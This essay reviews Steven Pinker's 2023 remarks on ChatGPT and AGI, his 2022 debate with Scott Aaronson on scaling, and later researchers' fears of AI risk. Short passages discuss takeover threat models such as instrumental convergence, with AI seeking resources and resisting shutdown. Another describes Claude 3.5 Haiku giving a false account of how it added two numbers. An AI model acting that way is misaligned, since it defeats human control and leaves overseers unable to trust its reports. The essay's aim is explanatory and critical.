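# Steven Pinker's 2023 view of ChatGPT, and the replies to it

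## What Pinker said about ChatGPT in February 2023

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who studies language and the mind, and the author of *The Language Instinct*. He has long championed the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of information processing.

On 14 February 2023, Harvard's news site, the Harvard Gazette, published *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, an interview with Steven Pinker about the chatbot OpenAI had released the previous November. Pinker called ChatGPT an "alien intelligence" that writes well without understanding the world. He also dismissed the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, as incoherent. People who expected or feared more from the technology disputed both judgments. Pinker was still arguing about the dangers of AI in 2026, in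 open letters with the writer Scott Alexander.

### How ChatGPT worked

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write and answer questions by being trained to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." An untrained model fills the gap more or less at random. The training procedure compares the guess with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the right word slightly more probable.

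Suppose the model at first gives "right" a probability of 2 percent. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 3.9. If training raises the probability to 60 percent, the error falls to about 0.5. Training lowers the average error over an enormous amount of text. The trained model then writes by picking a probable next word, adding it to the text and repeating. Several words are usually plausible ("around" and "back" would also work here), and the model chooses partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

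A model with only this training can complete sentences but converses poorly. OpenAI (2022) therefore added a second stage, in which human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative answers from the model by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to train a scoring program, then tuned ChatGPT to score highly on it. ChatGPT was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022, so Pinker was judging a system about a year old. Its successor, GPT-4, came out on 14 March 2023, a month after the interview, as Guzman reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023).

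In its introduction to the interview, the Gazette, not Pinker, wrongly credits ChatGPT with the ability to "continuously learn and improve its responses." A trained model stays the same, sometimes for months or years, however many people chat with it, as Willison explains in *Training is not the same as chatting* (2024). Each new conversation starts from scratch. The program can seem to learn during a chat because the whole conversation so far is part of its input each time it produces another word.

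That input can make a large difference. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports how the earlier model GPT-3 did on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. With the same parameters, GPT-3 scored 14.4 percent when it was given no examples and 41.5 percent when it was given sample questions and answers before each new question.

Even so, the Gazette's remark is partly true. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. But ChatGPT improves when OpenAI trains and releases a new version, not during a conversation.

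### Fluent prose without understanding

Pinker began by saying that ChatGPT had surprised him. He said intuition fails when people try to imagine the statistical patterns in half a trillion words of text and what 100 billion parameters can capture of them. He would not have guessed that such a system could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump. That takes more than knowing which word tends to follow which, because the output has to keep the shape of Lincoln's speech while taking on Trump's vocabulary and digressions. Pinker attributed this ability to "patterns of patterns of patterns of patterns" that humans cannot fathom.

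Pinker, a psychologist of language, conceded that ChatGPT could produce plausible, relevant and well-structured prose without overt goals, explicitly represented facts or any understanding of the world, all of which he and others might have thought necessary.

Pinker clarified what he meant by understanding later in the interview, when he described a true "semantic search engine", one that could search for an idea instead of a string of characters. It would need a conceptual model of the world, with symbols for people, places, objects and events, and representations of goals and causal relations. He thought this was closer to how the human mind works, and that language models lacked it. In a language model, he said, a "fact" is smeared across billions of tiny numerical adjustments, so nobody can trace it to a source.

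Pinker cited ChatGPT's blunders as evidence that it lacked understanding. It had written, for example, that the United States has had four female presidents, including Luci Baines Johnson, in office from 1973 to 1977. (She is a daughter of President Lyndon Johnson and never held the office.) Pinker called such fluent, confidently worded false statements confabulation.

His other main example came from his teaching. For 25 years he had opened his introductory psychology course by showing that the best AI still lacked common sense, and in 2023 he was afraid that ChatGPT would ruin the lecture. So he asked it whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m. The program answered that this was not specified. Pinker concluded that it did not grasp that people live for continuous stretches and that the dead stay dead, because it had never come across a text that made this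 explicit.

The invented presidents are good evidence of confabulation. OpenAI had already warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers in its ChatGPT launch post, where it explained that it had no source of truth to check answers against during reinforcement learning.

Mabel is a weaker example. Pinker also mentioned that ChatGPT did know that goldfish don't wear underpants, though probably few of its training texts said so. If a gap in the training text explains the failure on Mabel, something else must explain the success on goldfish. ChatGPT's reply that there was "no information provided" about noon also looks a lot like excess caution. OpenAI acknowledged in its post that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it can answer correctly, and that slightly rephrasing a question can turn a claim not to know into a correct answer. Asking one question once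 isn't enough to distinguish excess caution from ignorance about death.

Pinker's best-known number is 15,000 years, which he used to describe how much text the model needed. Three words a second for eight hours is 86,400 words a day, or about 31.5 million a year with no days off. At this pace, half a trillion words take roughly 15,850 years.

He seems to have used the figures for GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues give as 175 billion parameters and data sets totaling 499 billion tokens. But a token is a piece of text, about three quarters of a word by Willison's estimate, and training used only 300 billion of them. That makes about 225 billion words, or a little over 7,100 years of reading. This is about half his number, but his point still holds. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cites an estimate that a young American child hears around 6 million words a year. At that rate, a ten-year-old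 has heard 60 million words, about one for every 3,750 in GPT-3's training.

Pinker used the word "alien" in the interview to mean that the program performs astonishing feats in a way unlike the human mind, since people learn to speak and solve problems without reading half a trillion words. He also saw a scientific use for this difference, because a system that seems on the surface to duplicate human understanding but falls short of it in places might help show what human understanding consists of.

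The calculation shows that people and language models learn differently, but it is much weaker evidence of what each has learned. A program that learned from that much text could end up with or without a working model of people, objects and causes, and the reading time would be the same.

### AGI as an incoherent idea

The Harvard Gazette then asked whether OpenAI's goal of building AGI was advisable or even possible. Pinker answered that the idea was incoherent, like the idea of a "general machine". He said people can imagine Superman flying and seeing through walls, but that doesn't make those powers physically possible. In the same way, he said, they can fantasize about a superintelligence that works out how to make them immortal, bring about world peace or take over the universe. He had already compared superintelligence to superpowers in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott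 Aaronson. Real intelligence, he said, is a set of algorithms for solving particular kinds of problems in particular kinds of worlds.

He came back to this at the end, when the Gazette asked whether humans would stay "on top". He called that the wrong framing, because no single scale of intelligence covers all conceivable minds. He said there are as many intelligences as there are goals and worlds. IQ measures differences among humans, and he saw no reason to extend it upward to an "everything-deducer", which he said would still know only what it could observe of the world.

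Pinker's objections are strong if AGI means a mind that can deduce everything. The best of them is probably his point about observation, that no amount of intelligence can replace data nobody has collected. But AGI more often means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people do. A large enough collection of particular algorithms could meet that standard without being omniscient, even if intelligence has no single scale. Pinker's argument doesn't rule out such a system. At most, it suggests that the system would be very good at some tasks and poor at others, which wouldn't make the idea of AGI incoherent.

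The remark irritated some early readers. In an online discussion in March 2023, one replied that general machines have existed for over 70 years, because any computer can in principle perform any computation that another can. This reply weakens the analogy but does less damage to the claim behind it, because a computer that can run any program still needs the right program for each problem, and Pinker was talking about the programs. Another reader, who studies Indonesian and Spanish, had just had a conversation with a chatbot that switched between the two languages, which was unimaginable four years earlier, and thought Pinker's picture of what AI can do was quickly going out of date.

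### Countermeasures and forecasts

When asked about disinformation, jobs and his own worries, Pinker said that fear of new technologies always comes from imagining the worst that can happen without considering the countermeasures people would take. He expected readers to grow skeptical of machine-written text, and noted that journalists had already stopped having GPT write their columns about GPT because readers recognized the gimmick. He also expected professional and moral guardrails, such as Harvard's honor pledge, and possibly technologies that watermark or detect a model's output.

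Pinker also saw a psychological source of resistance in people's desire for authenticity. A collector might pay $100,000 for John F. Kennedy's golf clubs even though they are indistinguishable from others of the period. Pinker thought this desire was even stronger for stories and editorials, where knowing that a real person is behind the writing changes how people receive it.

Pinker was relaxed about students using ChatGPT. It worried him no more than websites with downloadable term papers did, partly because its essays were, "at least so far", easy to detect by their made-up quotations and references. He said little about jobs, except that people perhaps should not be paying an expensive lawyer's hourly rate for a will or a divorce agreement that a machine could generate.

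Some of these defenses work only while the model keeps making mistakes. Fake references reveal a machine-written essay only as long as the model invents them. Pinker also thought "forehead-slapping blunders", such as the claim that nine women can make a baby in one month, would help turn people against machine text, but he expected blunders to become rarer. The taste for authenticity doesn't depend on mistakes, but it offers little protection to writing such as divorce agreements, where few readers care who the author is.

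His forecasts were mostly modest:

- Language models will improve, but he doubted that they would improve exponentially.
- Human feedback will make the "clangers" fewer, but with infinitely many possible questions some will remain.
- Machines exceed humans in some challenges and not in others, and "probably always will".
- People will come to accept that artificial minds are better at retrieving and digesting large amounts of information, much as they accepted the limits of their own memory and calculation.
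- A language model could be tremendously useful for search, as long as it "stops making stuff up".

Some of Pinker's predictions are harder to test than others. He did not say what quantity would fail to grow exponentially, and the result could depend on whether one measures, say, the length of task a model can complete or its score on an exam. The prediction that some blunders will remain is nearly impossible to refute, since a single silly answer confirms it. The claim that machines will probably always be worse than people at something is bolder, because it has no end date.

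### Existential risk and the emails to Hanania

Pinker doesn't discuss human extinction in the interview. The Gazette didn't ask about it, and his remarks on countermeasures answered a question about disinformation and jobs. The reader who opened the March 2023 discussion noticed the omission and presumed that Pinker considered the risk very low, since he did not think AGI was possible.

Pinker's own words that spring showed that the inference was sound. Richard Hanania, a political writer, had published an article about diminishing returns to intelligence and what they mean for controlling AI, and he then posted the email discussion with Pinker that it prompted. In it, Hanania brought up disputes over the general factor, or *g*, a statistical factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. He suggested that defending *g* against poor objections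 may have misled people by priming them to place all species and machines on a single scale of intelligence. Pinker had rejected such a scale in the Gazette when he refused to extend IQ beyond humans.

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen also posted a passage by Pinker on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. The passage comes from Pinker's dialogue with Hanania, where Cowen sends readers for the rest, and it ends with an email sign-off. Cowen called Pinker harsh and added that his own view was not far off.

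Pinker wrote that discussions of an existential threat from AI had lost touch with evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI, sociology and the history of technology. He blamed a habit of thought he found in parts of two overlapping movements, the rationalists, who try to improve human reasoning, and the effective altruists, who look for the ways of doing the most good. He said they start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another until they are far beyond anything plausible. He wrote that this method "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain" and leaves out the countless physical and human nuisances that get in the way of any plan. Elsewhere in the emails he asked why an AI would have the goal of killing everyone, and he called it a dubious use of talent for brilliant people to devote their careers to the question. He had made a longer case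 against such fears in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

The arithmetic behind the point about chains is correct. If a conclusion needs six steps and each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 26 percent chance of being true. At 50 percent per step, the chance is less than 2 percent. But a 26 percent chance of extinction would be terrifying, so the argument is reassuring only if most of the steps are quite unlikely, which has to be shown for each one. The argument also assumes a single route to disaster, and if there are several, blocking one leaves the others open.

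One reader of the exchange complained that Pinker had given reasons not to be convinced by the case for danger, which is different from giving reasons to think there is no danger. Another thought that even a 2 percent chance of AI killing everyone within 200 years would justify spending money on the problem.

The sharpest reply came from a reader who challenged Pinker's trust that engineers would build safety into their systems as a matter of course. Pinker had mentioned the ground-fault circuit interrupter, a device that cuts the current before it can electrocute someone. The reader pointed out that the device dates from the 1960s and that American electrical codes began to require it only later, after homes had been wired for decades and many people had died from shocks and fires.

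## The debate with Scott Aaronson on whether larger models would understand

Pinker had already debated many of the same questions in June 2022, in emails with Scott Alexander, the cognitive scientists Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter, and the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson. They discussed whether ever larger versions of GPT-3 would one day do all the intellectual work that humans do. According to Aaronson (2022) in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker, Marcus, Davis and Hofstadter were struck more by GPT-3's blunders, while Alexander and Aaronson were struck more by its abilities. Pinker then wrote an essay, which Aaronson posted on his blog on 27 June with his own response and Pinker's reply. The two had a second exchange on 21 July.

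### A mechanism or a feat

Pinker's essay distinguished two questions. The cognitive science question is whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does. The engineering question is whether scaling (adding parameters, training data and computing power) is the way to better AI, or whether engineers need other mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and rules for reasoning with it.

Pinker answered no to the first question. He was skeptical on the second, and thought it made little sense to ask whether scaling would lead to AGI, because nobody had specified what general intelligence would consist of. If intelligence is a mechanism and not magic, he wrote, it is something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment." A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. So he expected no superintelligence (AI far more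 capable than the best humans at almost everything), "just better and better gadgets."

Andrew Gauthier, a commenter on the post, found a gap in the basketball example. The strategy changes with the goal and the rules, but the same player can work out the strategy in each case, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. People want to know whether one AI system can handle such different tasks.

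Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence. He instead described an AI that responds to any situation as Albert Einstein would, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson argued that if thinking is computation, as Pinker also believes, a simulation of Einstein's brain could do this in principle. He concluded that whether anyone can build a superintelligence is an engineering question, and allowed that the answer might be "not for millennia."

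Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". For example, Einstein proposed a world government as the way to avoid nuclear war. Speed also helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If each extra element in a theory doubles the number of theories to check, a thousandfold speedup allows for only about ten more elements, because ten doublings make 1,024. Faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments either.

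The point about experiments is good, but the point about search is weaker. As Aaronson noted in the comments, his imaginary machine already had Einstein's talent for skipping hopeless theories before he sped it up. Davis gave the example of a mediocre physicist of 1910 who, at a thousand times the speed, would presumably produce thousands of mediocre papers. But Davis also granted that a sped-up Einstein might have produced the 1905 papers within a day and general relativity within a week. He doubted only that anyone could know how much more would have followed. That concession supports most of Aaronson's case, since doing a decade of Einstein's best work in a week would fit almost anyone's idea of superintelligence.

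In the July round, which Aaronson posted as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker made the comparison with Superman that he later repeated to the Gazette. He granted that people would recognize Superman's powers on sight, but wrote that nobody could produce them by scaling up anabolic steroids. Aaronson answered that he thought he had been disputing a different claim. He argued that a perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea that physics forbids, and that if superintelligence is coherent too, somebody has to show what forbids it. He saw no reason to think the human brain was anywhere near the physical limit, since the width of the birth canal and the supply of energy had limited its size, and evolution never selected it for number theory.

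Pinker is right to warn against treating a vivid scenario as a forecast. His example in the comments was driving, which AI had still not mastered after years of investment, even though the task has simple goals, three degrees of freedom and enormous commercial rewards. But Superman is a poor comparison for a sped-up Einstein, because Einstein was a real person. Aaronson's argument shows that a very intelligent machine could exist, but it doesn't show whether adding parameters to a text predictor brings anyone closer to one.

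Aaronson had once asked for a mechanism himself. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes a comment in which he recalled hearing the thesis that human-level AI would simply emerge once computers were fast enough. He had thought it one of the stupidest he had ever heard, because computing cycles weren't "magical pixie dust" and someone would have to figure out what to do with them, which might take centuries. He conceded that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution."

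### The case for scaling

What had changed minds by 2022 was partly GPT-3 itself and partly a regularity that researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University had reported two years earlier. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, the average error in predicting the next token. When training data was plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a very simple way:

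L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

Nc is a constant, about 88 trillion for their data. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the loss by 10^0.076 (about 1.19), a cut of about 16 percent. At 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 10 percent for the right token. At 15 billion, the loss is 1.93 and the probability is 14.5 percent.

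Larger models bring small gains for the money. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. In a comment on Aaronson's first post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed out that a model ten times bigger is usually somewhat better, not ten times better. He added that a model a hundred times bigger costs about 10,000 times as much to train, because it needs more tokens and each token takes more computation to process.

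Still, the gains were dependable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the top of their range, though they noted that it must flatten eventually. A company could therefore estimate a huge model's loss before paying to train it. There was also an argument that a lower loss might bring understanding, because some words are hard to predict without knowing how things work. For example, some grasp of what being alive involves helps a model put a high probability on the right ending for "Mabel was alive at nine and at five, so at noon she was ...".

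The formula was fitted to one family of experiments. According to *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), such laws usually hold everything else constant, including the model's design and training data, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted different coefficients in 2022. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which the loss can't fall, and treats the law as a local description, not a theorem.

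Even a law that predicted the loss perfectly would leave Pinker's question open, because the loss is an average over every token in the text. A model can lower it by getting better at surnames and stock phrases without getting better at causes or time. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly to someone who checks only the final answers, even while the loss falls smoothly. If a problem needs twenty correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves it about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it solves the problem 12 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 36 percent of the time.

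### Whether the answers are right

In 2022 Aaronson expected that by the end of the decade people would know whether larger models could represent the outside world, reject absurd premises and produce original mathematical proofs. "Understanding" covers several things here, and a model may have some without the others. It may answer correctly without representing the world, or represent the world in a way that has little in common with human thought.

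The first evidence on whether a larger model would give right answers supported Pinker. A few months after Pinker asked ChatGPT about Mabel, Arkoudas asked its successor, GPT-4, a very similar question, reported in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023). Mable had a heart rate of 75 at 9 a.m. and a blood pressure of 120/80 at 7 p.m., and she died at 11 p.m. Was she alive at noon? GPT-4 replied that both measurements showed she was alive at those times, but that it couldn't be certain about noon, and it recommended a healthcare professional. Excess caution might explain the medical advice, but not why the reply called for more information about her condition between 7 and 11 p.m., which has no bearing on whether she was alive at noon.

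In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested models on how long events last, what order they come in and whether the models' answers were consistent. Larger models did not always do better. They suggest that one reason is that the order of sentences in a text is only weakly related to the order of the events, which makes the training data a poor guide to time. This is close to what Pinker suspected about Mabel. In *ChronoSense* (2025), models judged true-or-false statements about the timing of events and scored higher on average when the statement used "before" than when it used "after". Someone reasoning from a timeline would get both right or both wrong, because if the battle came before the treaty, the treaty came after the battle.

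The models in those tests date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors can do far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Memorized text can't easily explain a jump like that, because the puzzles were built to be new.

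A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared the same month. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2022, Aaronson had given proving it as an example of a narrow goal at which an AI might one day beat the best humans. Pinker had described AI's route in physics as training a network on billions of solved problems and hoping it would "soak up the statistical patterns." The 2026 models' training text contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whatever patterns they learned from it.

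This is strong evidence against the idea that mistakes like the one about Mabel showed a limit on what the models could learn to do. It is less clear that scaling caused the improvement. Since 2022 the companies have also trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and have let them write out long chains of reasoning before answering. On ARC-AGI-3, a change of setup raised the same model's score by almost 30 points. So Pinker may have been right to doubt that size alone would be enough, although the improvement did not come from the database and rules he had in mind.

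Errors have also persisted, as Pinker told the Gazette they would. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14 percent of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website.

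An error rate of 14 percent is bad for voters, but it is weak evidence about understanding. Voting rules differ from place to place and change between elections, so a well-informed person working from last year's rules would get some of them wrong too. The question about Mabel is stronger evidence, because people can tell that she was alive at noon without looking anything up.

### Whether models represent the world

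Pinker argued against scaling on the assumption, shared with Marcus and Davis, that language models have no world model and that enormous training sets can at best compensate for the lack. Hardly anyone could check this in 2022, because training might have built a world model inside the network without any engineer designing it, and test scores alone wouldn't reveal it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its answer, Austin, could have come from a similar sentence in its training data or from an intermediate step identifying the state as Texas. To find out, the researchers built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognizable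 idea, and traced which features activated which others. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with the features for "capital" to produce Austin. A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributed.

Then they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, which they had found with a sentence about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento, which it would not have done if it had only memorized a sentence about Dallas. *ADAG* (2026) describes very similar circuitry that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another company, so the result isn't unique to Claude.

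Pinker had also said that ChatGPT worked without overt goals. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues often found features for a possible rhyme word already active before the model began the line, and changing these features changed how the line ended. This planning looks like a small goal. They found it in about half the poems they examined, but their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are the successes.

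The best evidence for Pinker comes from a study of planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, using the positions of planets in place of words. The model learned to predict orbits almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99 percent of the variation in systems outside its training data. The researchers wanted to know whether it had found the law behind the orbits, as Newton did, or only their shapes, as Kepler did before him.

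So the researchers trained the model further on a sample of the true gravitational forces and had it predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A program that searched for the formula best describing the model's predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

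The formula was still wrong when Vafa and colleagues gave the model two true force values from each test system, which left only the distance to vary, and when they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass. These tests partly answer the objection that a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so representing it would have improved the model's predictions very little.

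The orbit model was tiny and was not trained on text, so the result does not automatically apply to a chatbot. The researchers also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model the full path of a planet and ten force values, without saying what the numbers were, and asked it to fill in the other 440 force values. Most of the results were poor. The models mostly did not apply Newton's law, although all three could surely have recited it.

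The two studies are compatible. Claude 3.5 Haiku used a representation of Texas to answer a familiar kind of question, while the orbit model had to apply what it had learned to a new kind of question and couldn't. Vafa and colleagues found an intermediate case when they trained models on the board game Othello. The models nearly always chose legal moves, but one that had to reconstruct the board often got pieces wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. It had kept about as much of the board as its training task required. Pinker's claim that language models lack a model of the world is therefore too strong, but the partial models researchers have found fall well short of the general knowledge of people, objects and causes that he meant by understanding.

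### Whether they do it as people do

Pinker and Aaronson hardly disagreed about human likeness. Both compared AI to airplanes, which fly without copying birds, and Aaronson expected future systems to depart from the human model where convenient. Pinker's evidence that GPT differs from people went beyond the amount of text it needs. He wrote that hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television, because they need people and a situation to make sense of what they hear. GPT-3 learned from text alone. He also noted that baby talk looks nothing like the output of a half-trained GPT. Better benchmark scores don't refute either observation, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was still explaining why AI doesn't think or reason like humans in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026).

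When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, they traced two parallel processes. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other calculated from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they gave the correct answer, 95. When asked how it had done this, the model instead wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People learn this method at school and describe it in the texts the model learned from.

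## Researchers who grew more worried after GPT-4

Within a few months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, several eminent researchers said publicly that machines might overtake people much sooner than they had expected, and that this frightened them. One of them had sided with Pinker in the 2022 emails.

### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter, a professor at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from lifeless parts. In mid-2023, he explained his change of mind to Amy Jo Kim in the podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter*.

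He had learned to program at 15, on computers so rigid that one typing error ruined a program. He saw artificial intelligence as the art of making rigid systems behave fluidly, and he expected it to take hundreds of years. He saw no reason in principle why a computer could not rival a human mind, but he wasn't worried because he pictured machines slowly approaching that level and never passing it. Then a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, others beat some of the best Go players, and programs began to translate well, answer difficult questions and write poetry. He called it traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing."

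His fear predated GPT-4, which came late in that list. Years earlier he had told a room of about 20 Google engineers that their field terrified him. In 2023 he came to think that what he feared might happen sooner. He was torn between five years and 20, and admitted that he had no way of knowing.

He was scared partly by how these systems differ from people. They have far more knowledge than any person, and GPT-4 might do in a second what takes him an hour. He thought it might be all right for such successors to take over from people over several centuries, but this was happening in a few years. He found it conceivable, but not clear, that they would destroy humanity. He spoke at more length about the prospect that they would become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

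Hofstadter also disagreed with those who call a chatbot's output inherently meaningless. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that built sentences by choosing words at random, and he had wondered how its sentences differed from his own. He decided that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time. His program's words had not done this, but he thought that chatbots' words now did so "a great deal", even though ChatGPT had recently given him a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1. He went on from meaning to ideas, then to thinking, and then to some degree of consciousness. His claim that their words have meaning is much better supported than the later steps. The entries in a railway timetable track the trains reliably, but nobody thinks a timetable has ideas. Hofstadter himself called his reasoning a slippery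 slope and said that nobody knew how far down it the systems were.

Hofstadter still didn't trust these systems, though. In an essay for The Atlantic that July, excerpted in The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023), he called it a deep mistake to treat systems that "have never had a single experience in the real world outside of text" as reliable authorities. If enough people made that mistake, he wrote, it would undermine the nature of truth on which society rests. This is compatible with the interview, since a speaker can mean something and still be wrong. His view is close to Pinker's on whether to believe a chatbot, but the two differ widely on whether it means anything by its words. Hofstadter was still worried in November 2026, when he and Pinker signed a statement criticizing Anthropic's record on safety.

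### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's language models. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. That week he cut his estimate to 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence, and in August 2025 he still called that range a reasonable bet.

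Hinton had spent decades trying to make computers learn more like brains. By 2023 he suspected that computers already had the better method, because identical copies of a digital model can share what they learn. Suppose two copies have a parameter set to 0.50. Training on medical texts would raise it by 0.04 in one copy, and training on legal texts would lower it by 0.02 in the other. The average change is +0.01, so both copies move to 0.51. When this is done for every parameter, each copy learns something from texts that only the other one read. Thousands of copies can do this at once. Brains can't, because no two are wired alike and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. People have to pass on what they know in words, which is slow.

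He also estimated that GPT-4 had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet stored hundreds of times more facts than any one person knows.

Hinton's argument about sharing explains how a machine can get through the 15,000 years of reading that Pinker describes. This sharing happens during training, not during a finished chatbot's conversations. People are still far better at learning from little data, so which method is better depends on whether data or time is scarce.

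Reports of how likely Hinton thinks a catastrophe is vary widely. *The three main doctrines* gives 50 percent, while Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives 10 to 50 percent. Hinton's own remarks in June 2024 account for most of the spread. He said that his independent impression was above 50 percent, but that he lowered it to 10 to 20 percent to allow for the opinions of people who disagreed with him. In 2025 he suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby. A baby's control over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

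Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. He told WNYC Studios that he had signed the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, because the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had risen unexpectedly fast. He feared disruption to democracies in the short term and loss of control in the years after. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as giving a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" in 2023. He based that figure on a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI would then be turned against humanity on a large scale, either on its own or through human misuse. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that judges whether statements are true and has no goals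 of its own. That October he and Hinton signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and the public supports it. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent his views.

### Whether being unlike people makes a machine dangerous

Pinker called ChatGPT alien and then described what it lacked. Hinton also sees it as unlike us, but this worries him because some of the differences favor the machine. He is right that a mind can differ from ours without being worse, and Pinker's examples of missing common sense have no bearing on the advantage machines have because they can be copied.

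But learning better than humans do doesn't give a system a motive to harm them. Chess programs play in ways no human does and beat every human, but they threaten nobody because they have no goals outside the game and control nothing outside it. A dangerous system would need goals that conflict with human survival or freedom, some means of acting on them (money, machines, access to computers, people willing to help) and opponents who fail to stop it. The usual argument about goals is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and not being switched off. If this is true, it applies to a humanlike mind as much as to an alien one, so the danger wouldn't come from how much the system differs from humans.

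The difference does make a machine harder to predict. People judge one another by assuming that others work roughly as they do, so they infer that a colleague who is honest in small things will probably be honest in large ones. That inference is less reliable for a system like Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose explanation of how it added two numbers described carrying the 1 when its network had used a different method. Good behavior in tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how likely a disaster is.

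### Why Aaronson was not terrified

Aaronson had more faith in scaling than Pinker did, and in 2023 he was working on safety at OpenAI. In early March, days before GPT-4 came out, he published *Why am I not terrified of AI?* on his blog. It begins by criticizing academics who keep announcing what AI will never do. Friends in the rationalist movement had been asking Aaronson why he wasn't more afraid, since he saw the problem with such claims so clearly.

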